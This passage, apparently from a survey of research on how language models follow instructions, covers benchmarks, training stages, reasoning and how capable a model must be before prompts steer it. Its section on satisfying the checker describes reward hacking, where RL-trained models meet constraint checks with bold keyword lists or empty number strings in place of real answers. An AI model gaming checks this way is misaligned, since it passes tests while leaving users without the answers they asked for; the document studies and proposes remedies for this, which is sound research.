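| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 63.5% |
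| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 77.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 82.9% |

The order is exactly reversed. The comparison covers only four models, though, and Fable 5's IFBench score comes from Dataconomy's *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)*, a page that misprints two other scores as 926% and 533%. That IFBench score does fit the pattern of the other Claude models.

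General ability and instruction following clearly rise together over the whole range of models, from GPT-2 to the current leaders, so the reversal doesn't mean that general ability is bad for instruction following. Among very capable models, differences in IFBench scores seem to come from something else. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put most of their effort into coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product, an explanation that fits the clustering by developer.

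Models also rank differently on different tests of instruction following. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 20 points higher than the Claude models on IFBench, but on *IFHierBench* prompts with three levels of nesting, it passed 6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 22.7%. Qwen3-235B came last on *Inverse IFEval* and Llama-3.1-70B came last on IHEval's conflicting instructions, though both scored well on ordinary instructions.

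Model rankings can differ between languages even when the instructions are the same. Across the nine models in *XIFBench*, the rank correlation between prompt-level scores is 0.87 for English and Swahili but 0.57 for English and Chinese. The correlation with Chinese is lower mainly because Llama-3.1-70B falls from third place in English to eighth in Chinese, while GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, rises from ninth to fifth.

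Compliance also depends on which part of the output an instruction applies to. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to reason in or how long to reason. All of them complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder problems. These models can follow similar instructions in their answers much more often, so what they learned about following instructions in answers did not carry over to their reasoning.

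"Instruction following" is best treated as several related skills, at least when comparing strong models. These skills include meeting precise constraints, keeping track of many constraints at once, giving the right instruction priority, and overriding a habit. Results like these can't show how many distinct skills there are, because each test used different models and settings. To find out, one tester would need to run a few dozen models of similar strength on all the tests and see which scores rise and fall together.

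*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) has a good design for testing whether following an instruction is separate from doing the task in small models. It gives a familiar task with an instruction that changes the objective, then scores the output against the original answer. A model that still produces the original answer can evidently do the task but has not followed the instruction. Running the test on models of several sizes shows whether the two abilities improve together.

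### What one published score can support

An IFEval score above 90% is evidence that a model can handle ordinary formatting rules in English, but of little else. A difference of a few points above that level is no reason to prefer one model to another.

On IFBench, a difference of less than about 5 points between two models could easily be chance. A difference of 20 points, like the one between Gemini and Claude, is real, but it only reflects how well the models follow one or two precise constraints in a single English prompt. A buyer who needs a model to fill in nested JSON should look at IFHierBench instead, and one who needs Swahili should ignore English scores.

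Leaderboards can also list a score under the wrong benchmark. Hermes 3 70B is first on LLM Stats' IFBench page with 81.2%, ahead of both Qwen3.5 models. Hermes 3 dates from 2024, and the best models of early 2025 scored below 50% on IFBench, so the 81.2% is almost certainly an IFEval score entered by mistake.

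## How training changes the ability

Most chat models are trained in stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, and supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, turns it into an instruction-tuned model. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give the kinds of response that people or a judge model prefer. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and a program or judge scores them. Each stage can improve instruction following, but reinforcement learning can also teach a model to score well without answering the request.

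### The first instruction-tuned models

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions using ten templates each. They sorted the datasets into 12 kinds of task and left whichever kind they wanted to test out of the training. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in its prompt.

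However, instruction tuning improved performance on new kinds of task only in the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, and it made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tasks used in tuning had taken up all of the small models' capacity.

Later models overcame that limit. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tuned T5 models, the largest of which has 11 billion parameters, on up to 1,836 tasks. Their scores on unseen tasks rose steadily each time the number of training tasks doubled, and only the smallest model stopped improving before the full 1,836. T5 has a different design from FLAN's base model, so the number of tasks may not be the only reason the results differ. Today, some models with 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval.

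FLAN's training tasks came from academic datasets. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, along with some that their 40 contractors wrote. They trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
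2. Contractors ranked several responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which response people would prefer.
3. The first model answered 31,000 more prompts, and reinforcement learning made responses with a high predicted preference more likely.

Contractors preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably. But most of these results measure preference, and people may prefer a response for its tone or accuracy even if it breaks a constraint.

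Developers have since automated much of this work. Stronger models write many of the training responses, and programs and judge models provide much of the feedback. Many developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model.

### Following instructions without being taught to

A base model may need only a little training before it starts to answer requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without showing it the instructions they answered. A judge then compared this model's answers to new requests with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. The model trained only on responses won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model without further training won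 2.4%.

One explanation is that the base model can already match responses to instructions, but gives every proper response a lower probability than some other continuation, such as more instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%.

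Even training on a single unsuitable task could produce some of the effect. A model trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons and would write an ordinary recipe when asked for one. Training on chess games did not help (2.1%). Hewitt and colleagues also tried adjusting the base model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules, without changing its weights. The rules made the response more likely to end as it got longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words or symbols by fixed amounts. That version won 24.4% of comparisons.

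Llama 2 may have seen instruction data during pretraining, so the researchers repeated the main experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The result was almost the same (43.7%).

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed the meaning from the task descriptions used in instruction tuning and kept only the information about which outputs were allowed. Models trained on these descriptions did about as well as those trained on the full ones. With little training data, an instruction-tuned model scored 43% on classification tasks, while guessing at random among the permitted answers scored 42.6%. The untuned model scored 30%, so tuning may have taught it little more than the format of an answer.

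The FLAN paper reports a different result from Kung and Peng's. A version trained with no instructions and another trained with only the task and dataset names both did much worse on unseen tasks than the version trained with full instructions. Kung and Peng kept the information about permitted outputs and used T5 instead of FLAN's base model. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

These experiments suggest that the early stages of training mostly bring out the base model's existing ability to answer requests. Following precise constraints, such as keeping to a word limit or avoiding commas, takes more training, and none of the experiments tested it.

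### What each stage added to Tulu 3

Ai2's 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 is a useful case because its developers released the model from each stage of training. Pyatkin and colleagues tested these versions, then trained the direct preference optimization (DPO) version further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each response. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to general requests with a reference model's answers. GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

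| Version of Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Released version, after Ai2's own RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO version after RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

DPO improved every score, with the largest gain on general answers. The extra RLVR training on constraints added 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, whose constraint types were not in the training data. The largest gain was on IFBench's word constraints, from 7% to 48%. But the AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points, more than half of what DPO had added.

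### How RLVR on constraints works

The training prompts combine ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval's list and 29 new types. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$\text{reward} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the program's verdict on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that let the trainer make some constraints count for more.

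Suppose a prompt has three constraints, each worth 1 point, and the model writes four responses that meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for that prompt:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

The mean reward here is 2 points, so training makes the response with 3 points more likely and the one with 1 point less likely. The two responses with 2 points have no effect. (Pyatkin and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt.) If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, that prompt doesn't change the model, so prompts that are far too easy or far too hard are wasted.

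This method mainly makes occasional successes more frequent. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that two models scored over 20 points higher on IFEval when they had 64 attempts at each prompt and only the best counted. The models could already produce many of the compliant responses that training would need to reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data to see what helps a model generalise:

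- **More constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval never has more than three and IFBench never more than two.
- **More types.** A larger and more varied set of constraint types helped on unfamiliar constraints. Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out capitalisation or format constraints hardly mattered.
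- **Wider ranges.** A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse when tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked at least as well as training on exactly the test range, and often better.

The DPO version of Tulu 3 scored 89.7% on IFEval after further training with GRPO and 79.7% after further training with DPO on the same prompts and checkers. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. In this comparison, GRPO had a clear advantage only on familiar types of constraint.

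DPO may have done worse partly because it needs a fully correct response for each pair, whereas GRPO can reward responses that meet only some of the constraints. The five models that supplied the responses met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases, mostly on the same easy prompts. Only 2% of the fully correct responses were to prompts with five constraints, so DPO had few hard examples to learn from.

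### Satisfying the checker instead of the request

AlpacaEval scores fall because the reward depends only on the constraints. One training-style prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer must also contain certain keywords, have at least 972 words and highlight at least six sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over, and never solved the problem.

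This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the trainer wanted. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found signs of it in leading models. They had three judges rate how well each IFBench response answered the underlying request, ignoring the constraint. Models with higher IFBench scores tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request was rated 9.33 out of 10 when the prompt had no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

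Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a hard constraint leaves fewer good answers to choose from. But this response didn't need to lose quality, since a full explanation could easily contain five numbers. A model may therefore rank high on an IFBench leaderboard partly because it meets constraints at the expense of the answer. Training seems to contribute to this. In all three sizes or versions of Ai2's OLMo 3 that Yoon and colleagues compared, the model met more constraints after RLVR than before but answered the requests less well.

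Their diagnosis starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is high if the response meets the constraints, which is what the checker rewards. The second is high if the response would be a natural answer to the request without the constraints, and ordinary RLVR leaves this factor out. A list of bold keywords scores high on the first factor and very low on the second.

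Simply adding the second factor to the reward doesn't work. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, using the average log-probability of each token in the response:

$$\ell = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the probability comes from the model as it was before this training. The model learned to write long, repetitive text because repeated phrases are very easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

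Their remedy, CALIF, rewards a response for being likely enough but not suspiciously likely. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with its constraints and once without them. The log-probabilities of these answers, both measured against the request alone, give a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. In the usual case, where $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

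where $v$ is the share of constraints met and $\alpha$ is a small bonus, set to 0.1. (A response between the bounds that meets no constraint gets nothing.) The keyword list would probably fall below $\ell_0$ and miss the bonus, while endless repetition would exceed $\ell_1$ and lose the whole reward. The bonus can matter despite its size because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and many of them may meet the same constraints.

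The first two rows of the table are averages over Tulu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off. The other rows give the pass rates of two of these models on AdvancedIF's single requests.

| | Before RLVR | After ordinary RLVR | After CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Quality of the answer (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| AdvancedIF, Tulu 3 8B | 27.7% | 28.4% | 32.9% |
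| AdvancedIF, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 18.1% | 12.4% | 19.3% |

CALIF kept less than half of ordinary RLVR's gain on IFBench, but much of the rest came from sacrificing answer quality. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, the quality rating fell by 2.05 points with ordinary RLVR and by 0.28 with CALIF. The tendency to sacrifice quality also spread to prompts that the model had passed from the start, where ordinary RLVR lowered the rating by 1.26 points.

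The rubric results are the best evidence for the remedy because they don't depend on the checkers used in training. Across three rubric-based benchmarks, models trained with CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with ordinary RLVR did so in only 14. So a model can gain 18 points on IFBench and still become worse at following instructions in general.

Pyatkin and colleagues had tried a different remedy, using a reward model to rate each response that met at least one constraint. They added 1 to the response's reward if the rating was high and subtracted 0.5 if it was not. This kept the AlpacaEval score at 31.6, but the IFBench score rose only to 30, compared with 44.6 without the reward model. Yoon and colleagues tested a similar bonus based on a judge's ratings. With a stronger judge, the bonus led to better-rated answers than CALIF did, but CALIF scored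 higher on most of the rubric-based measures and needs no judge during training.

### Training with judges and rubrics

Code can't check tone or audience, so training only on constraints that code can check leaves out many that users care about. In the VerIF method of Peng and colleagues, code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges whether the response meets all the other constraints. The reward is the average of the two verdicts, each 0 or 1. The training set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

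VerIF raised the strict prompt-level IFEval score of the supervised version of Tulu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5%. The model's score on SysBench, which tests system prompts, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%, and its score on the third turn of Multi-IF's conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%. The training data contained only single-turn English requests, so the improvement carried over to other settings. Using only code or only the judge gave clearly worse results.

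General answers improved too, with AlpacaEval rising from 7.9 to 22.0. Pyatkin and colleagues saw a fall from 33.5 to 21.3, but their model had already been through DPO and started from a higher score. Both models ended up in about the same place, although the comparison is rough because the two teams' AlpacaEval scores for the same models differ by several points. VerIF may harm general quality less, but showing that would require starting from a model whose general quality is already high.

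A rubric can cover the request as well as its constraints, which makes the keyword trick much harder. He et al. introduced the AdvancedIF benchmark and also used rubrics to train a model. In their method, a model generates the rubrics, a judge trained on human verdicts applies them, and adjustments to the reward discourage attempts to mislead the judge. This training raised the model's AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points.

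Expert rubrics can produce large gains from a small amount of data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar work. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. The main part of the reward is the share of required criteria that a response meets, so a response that meets 28 of 30 gets a much higher reward than one that meets 15.

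Training on this set raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average criterion pass rate by 15.5 points on held-out prompts. That put it within half a point of a Qwen3 model about 60 times its size that had not been trained on the set. The smaller model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge, whose writers also produced AdvancedIF's prompts, so the gain on MultiChallenge is better evidence that the improvement is general.

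Rubric quality probably matters a good deal, because models trained with reinforcement learning learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Before using a criterion, Surge's experts check that the judge agrees with their own verdict. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a judge counted the phrase "his heart" as breaking a ban on alliteration in a poem, so the expert had to define poetic alliteration more precisely.

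### Coverage and quality of the training data

Results from small expert datasets suggest that quality matters more than quantity, but several earlier results suggest that training should cover many kinds of instruction. In *The Flan Collection*, performance on the training tasks peaked at about 200 tasks, while performance on unseen tasks was still rising at 1,836. FLAN also improved as its developers added new kinds of task, and training on a wider range of constraint types improved results on IFBench. The coverage has to match how people use the model, though. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN's data, contractors preferred its responses to those of a supervised baseline only 29.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT.

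More examples of the same kinds may add little or even do harm. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, trained models on a tenth of each of two popular datasets. They chose examples that, when placed in a prompt, made related instructions easier for the model, and skipped any too similar to those already chosen. For every combination of dataset and base model, a judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on the full dataset. Four other ways of choosing a tenth also beat training on the full data.

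Since every method worked, part of the benefit may come from training on less data. The main comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen tenth of the data, which would have tested this. Training on the full data still gave better results on some benchmarks, including maths for one dataset. Choosing the hardest examples is not a reliable way to find the most helpful ones. On one dataset, only 10% of the hardest tenth were also among the tenth that helped most with other instructions.

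Han and Huang's method selects for both coverage and quality, so the two can be combined. The evidence suggests collecting many kinds of instruction, with a modest number of good examples of each. No experiment here varies coverage and quality separately while holding the amount of data fixed, so it is still unclear how to trade one off against the other.

### Does reasoning help or hurt?

Two papers from May 2025 reported that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems, each with one to three constraints attached. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of cases. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the models it tested did worse on IFEval when told to reason step by step before answering.

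Some tests from 2026 suggest the opposite. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, found that two sizes of Qwen3 scored higher on AdvancedIF with reasoning on. The table shows how varied the comparisons are.

| Model | How reasoning was added | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | A prompt to think step by step | IFEval | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in reasoning mode | IFEval | 90.6% | 90.2% |
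| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Further training | IFEval | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training on long maths solutions | Maths with constraints | 16.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Built-in reasoning mode | AdvancedIF | 18.1% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Built-in reasoning mode | AdvancedIF | 30.9% | 41.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the model reasons. Li and colleagues found large drops mostly in ordinary models that were prompted to reason, and only small changes when models trained to reason used their built-in modes. In the responses they read, step-by-step reasoning helped with structure and rare words, but it often led models to focus on content at the expense of simple rules, or to add helpful remarks that broke them. They also trained a classifier to predict when reasoning would help. Using it recovered 10.7 of the 16.2 points that Llama-3-8B had lost, so that model would still have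 done better if it had never reasoned.

Training also matters. Fu and colleagues trained models only on maths, rewarding correct answers and, in some runs, marking off the reasoning. They didn't reward meeting constraints, so some forgetting is unsurprising. Three of their four base models changed by only one or two points, or about four to nine prompts, which could be chance. The loss for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, is too large to be chance. It lost 5.5 points without the reward for marking off its reasoning and 1.4 points with it.

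By contrast, Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models to reason while rewarding them for meeting constraints. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way scored 54.1% on IFBench, about 10 points more than Tulu 3, which started from the same base model but was trained without reasoning. The researchers concluded that reasoning improves generalisation, although the two models also differed in the amount of prior training.

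When a reasoning model and a separately trained chat model score differently, reasoning itself may not be the cause. Huang and colleagues tested whether models hold back advice from people who want to be heard. In some comparisons, reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than chat models from the same developers. But when the researchers turned reasoning on and off in 11 models, none did significantly worse with it on, and three did better.

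The effect of reasoning depends largely on the kind of constraint. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning lowered Qwen3's overall IFEval scores by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but changed the result on 10% to 20% of prompts from pass to fail or the reverse. With reasoning, the models did better overall on constraints that involve planning the whole response, such as its structure or a total count, but worse on constraints on exact local form, partly because reasoning changed the length of the answer. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan models showed the same split, although their overall scores rose.

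Reasoning thus slightly lowered Qwen3's score on IFEval but raised it by 6 to 10 points on AdvancedIF, where a prompt has about seven criteria. Both results come from the same model family and way of reasoning, so the difference must come largely from the tests. A request with many requirements gives the model more to plan than a single rule about commas does. *SyntaxBench* (2026) fits this pattern. On exact operations on letters, reasoning made no difference to Gemma4-31B on the easier tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when given one example.

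Long reasoning may still reduce compliance by putting more text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues found lower compliance when models reasoned for longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning. To separate length from difficulty, they forced a small model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and it met fewer constraints the longer it reasoned. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

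A tester deciding whether to turn reasoning on should compare the same model with and without it, using prompts with about as many constraints as those the model will get in actual use. The tester should also look at the results for each type of constraint separately.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Training a model to follow instructions in its answers doesn't ensure that it follows them while reasoning. *ReasonIF* gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with an instruction that applied either to the reasoning or to the answer. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the answer but 15.6% in the reasoning. No model ever complied when told to reason in JSON or entirely in capitals.

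Even high pass rates need to be compared with how often a model would comply without the instruction. The researchers set each word limit so that the model's reasoning would be short enough 20% of the time without any instruction, so a 20% pass rate would mean the instruction had no effect. Models complied most often when told which language to reason in. Every model did so more than 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. English was one of seven languages, so a model that always reasoned in English would have complied about 14% of the time.

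Models probably follow instructions less often in their reasoning than in their answers because developers usually reward the answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. Training can narrow this gap somewhat. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on examples of compliant reasoning raised the rate at which it followed instructions about its reasoning from 11% to 27%. Compliance in a model's answers is a poor guide to compliance in its reasoning, so prompts meant to shorten or structure the reasoning are best tested on the reasoning itself.

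## How capable a model must be before a prompt controls its behaviour

Prompt-based control means changing a model's behaviour through the text in its context, without changing its weights. It only works if the model is able enough to act on that text. The capability floor is the lowest level of ability at which a given prompt changes a given behaviour by a stated amount:

$$\text{floor} = \min\{a : \text{effect}(a) \ge d\}$$

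Here $a$ is a score on some measure of ability, $\text{effect}(a)$ is the instruction effect in a model with that score, and $d$ is the effect the deployer needs.

The minimum capability a model needs depends on the prompt, the behaviour and the size of the effect required, so no single number can show whether a model is "promptable". Qwen3-0.6B passes 58% of IFEval's prompts. A model of about the same size, told to answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, did so no more often than after an unrelated prompt. IFEval mostly tests instructions to use ordinary formats, while the prime-number instruction goes against a strong habit.

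Whether a prompt appears to control a model's behaviour also depends on how the tester measures it. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to express emotions such as anger or joy. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it picked the intended one every time. In open-ended writing, a judge recognised the intended emotion in 75% of cases. If the requirement were 90%, the same model and prompt would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

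### An early estimate of 22 billion parameters

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find how capable a model must be before a prompt controls its behaviour. It tested social bias in models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as InstructGPT was. The researchers saved each model at several points in this training, from 50 to 1,000 steps.

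They used three tests:

- **BBQ** asks questions that the text doesn't settle. One describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asks which was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is 0 if the model's other answers show no lean, and 1 if they all match the stereotype.
- **Winogender** has the model fill in a pronoun for someone with a given occupation, such as a nurse. The score is the correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and the actual share of women in that occupation.
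- **Law school admissions** asks whether a professor should admit a student to a class. The score is the difference in the probability of "yes" when only the student's race changes.

Each test had three versions. The first had no instruction, and the second added a plain request (for BBQ, "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes"). In the third, the model also reasoned about how to comply with the request before answering.

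In the 175-billion-parameter model, the plain request cut the BBQ bias score by about 43%, and the request with reasoning cut it by about 84%. On Winogender, the correlation was about 0.6 without an instruction and close to 0 with the request and reasoning. When the prompt gave the real employment statistics and asked the model to match them, the correlation rose to nearly 1. The prompts moved the same model in opposite directions, which is good evidence that it responded to what the instructions meant. In the admissions test, the model was 3 points less likely to admit Black students without an instruction. With the request and reasoning, it overcorrected and was 7 points more likely to admit them.

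Ganguli and colleagues concluded that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters, but two of their three tests are weak evidence for that number. Without an instruction, models smaller than 22 billion parameters had BBQ bias scores at or near 0, so there was almost no measured bias for an instruction to remove. (A model that guesses at random also scores about 0.) The same was true of the admissions test below 52 billion. Winogender is the better test because the correlation without an instruction was about the same at every size. On that test, the plain request started to work only at 22 billion parameters. The next smaller model had 13 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere between those two sizes.

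The amount of feedback training also mattered, even with the number of parameters fixed. After 50 steps, the largest model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black students than white students, with or without the plain request. After 1,000 steps, it was 10 points more likely to admit Black students when given the request, but still favoured white students without it. On Winogender, 50 steps were enough for the request to work, and more training made no clear difference.

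### Asking for more or less of a personality trait

In a second experiment, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) prompted for degrees of a behaviour instead of its presence or absence. For *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, they wrote prompts for nine levels of each of five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, by combining adjectives like "silent" or "talkative" with qualifiers like "a bit" or "extremely". The model then rated itself on a 300-item personality questionnaire that scores each trait from 1 to 5, so scores under the lowest and highest prompts can differ by at most 4 points.

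The three smallest models in this experiment, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, generally shifted by less than 2 points. Mistral 7B shifted by only 0.78 points on average. Models with more than 62 billion active parameters shifted by at least 3 points, and the largest, Flan-PaLM 540B, shifted by 3.67.

In 11 of the 12 models tested, the questionnaire scores rose in nearly the same order as the requested levels (the average rank correlation was at least 0.80). Almost all of these models were therefore capable enough for a deployer who only needs a model to become more agreeable when asked, but most of the small ones were not capable enough for a deployer who needs a shift of 3 points.

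A model had to be more capable to follow a prompt with more requirements. When the prompt targeted agreeableness alone, Flan-PaLM 8B's score moved from 2.37 to 4.12. When the prompt set all five traits at once, its score moved only from 2.88 to 3.52, about a third as far. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average with the five-trait prompt.

In some comparisons, training made a larger difference than size. The researchers checked whether each model's answers on two personality questionnaires agreed, since a score means little if they don't. The correlation was 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B and 0.59 for the 7-billion-parameter chat version. FLAN had shown in 2021 that instruction tuning could fail in small models, but by 2023 a small tuned model was a better candidate for prompting than a large untuned one.

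### Smaller models pass the old floors

Less than two years after the 22-billion figure appeared, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported a lower threshold. It repeated Winogender and parts of BBQ with seven models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters, and every model with at least 3.8 billion became fairer when asked. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 beat all three Llama 2 models on BBQ, including the 70-billion one, which the researchers attribute to Phi-3's safety training.

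The three smaller models failed. A 1-billion-parameter model performed worse with the instruction, and two versions of GPT-2 couldn't produce an answer in the right format. Liu and colleagues put the new threshold at 3.8 billion parameters, but they tested no models between 1 and 3.8 billion. The three models that failed were also base models, so they may have failed more because they lacked instruction tuning than because they were small.

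The study varied how explicit the instruction was. The vaguest version asked for an answer without gender stereotyping, the second mentioned stereotypes about occupations, and the third told the model to use "they". The second version helped the smaller capable models more than the 70-billion-parameter model, which was already close to unbiased. With the third, every model from 3.8 billion parameters up scored perfectly. A clearer prompt can therefore let a less capable model comply, at least when the deployer knows exactly what the right answer looks like. Models below 3.8 billion parameters didn't score perfectly even with the third version, so understanding an abstract idea of fairness was not their only difficulty.

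By 2026, much smaller models responded strongly to prompts. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction, used ordinary prompting as a baseline. It tested six models on IFEval and on seven personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, apathetic, humorous, impolite and optimistic. Judge models scored each response from 0 to 100 on how strongly it expressed the persona and on how coherent it was.

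| Model | IFEval, no instruction | IFEval, prompted | Persona, no instruction | Persona, prompted | Coherence, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 9.8% | 83.4% | 21.5 | 88.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 72.3% | 15.2 | 76.9 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 73.6% | 15.5 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.5% | 53.4% | 20.2 | 86.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.6% | 72.8% | 12.1 | 92.6 | 84.2 |
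| Phi-4-14B | 10.0% | 61.7% | 11.4 | 64.9 | 91.5 |

The smallest model has the highest IFEval score, and its persona score is 24 points higher than the largest model's. The smallest model's developer may have trained it heavily on IFEval's constraints, but it also scored highest of the five models that *DIAL* tested on part of IFBench, with 46.1% compared with 37.4% for the next best.

Two differences explain why the 1.2-billion-parameter model scores higher than Phi-4-14B on personas. Phi-4-14B refused the evil persona and scored 0.0 on it, which reflects what its training allows rather than its ability. The smaller model also starts from a higher level, mainly because it scores 48 on "hallucinating" without being prompted to. Leaving out the evil persona and subtracting the unprompted scores gives an average effect of 62 points for both models, even though Phi-4-14B is almost twelve times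 the size.

But its coherence fell from 92.7 without a persona to 68.4 with one, while Phi-4-14B's fell from 98.2 to 91.5. A deployer who needs a strong persona and a coherence of at least 80 would have to rule out LFM2.5-1.2B and Ministral-8B. Either might still suit a game character who is meant to talk nonsense.

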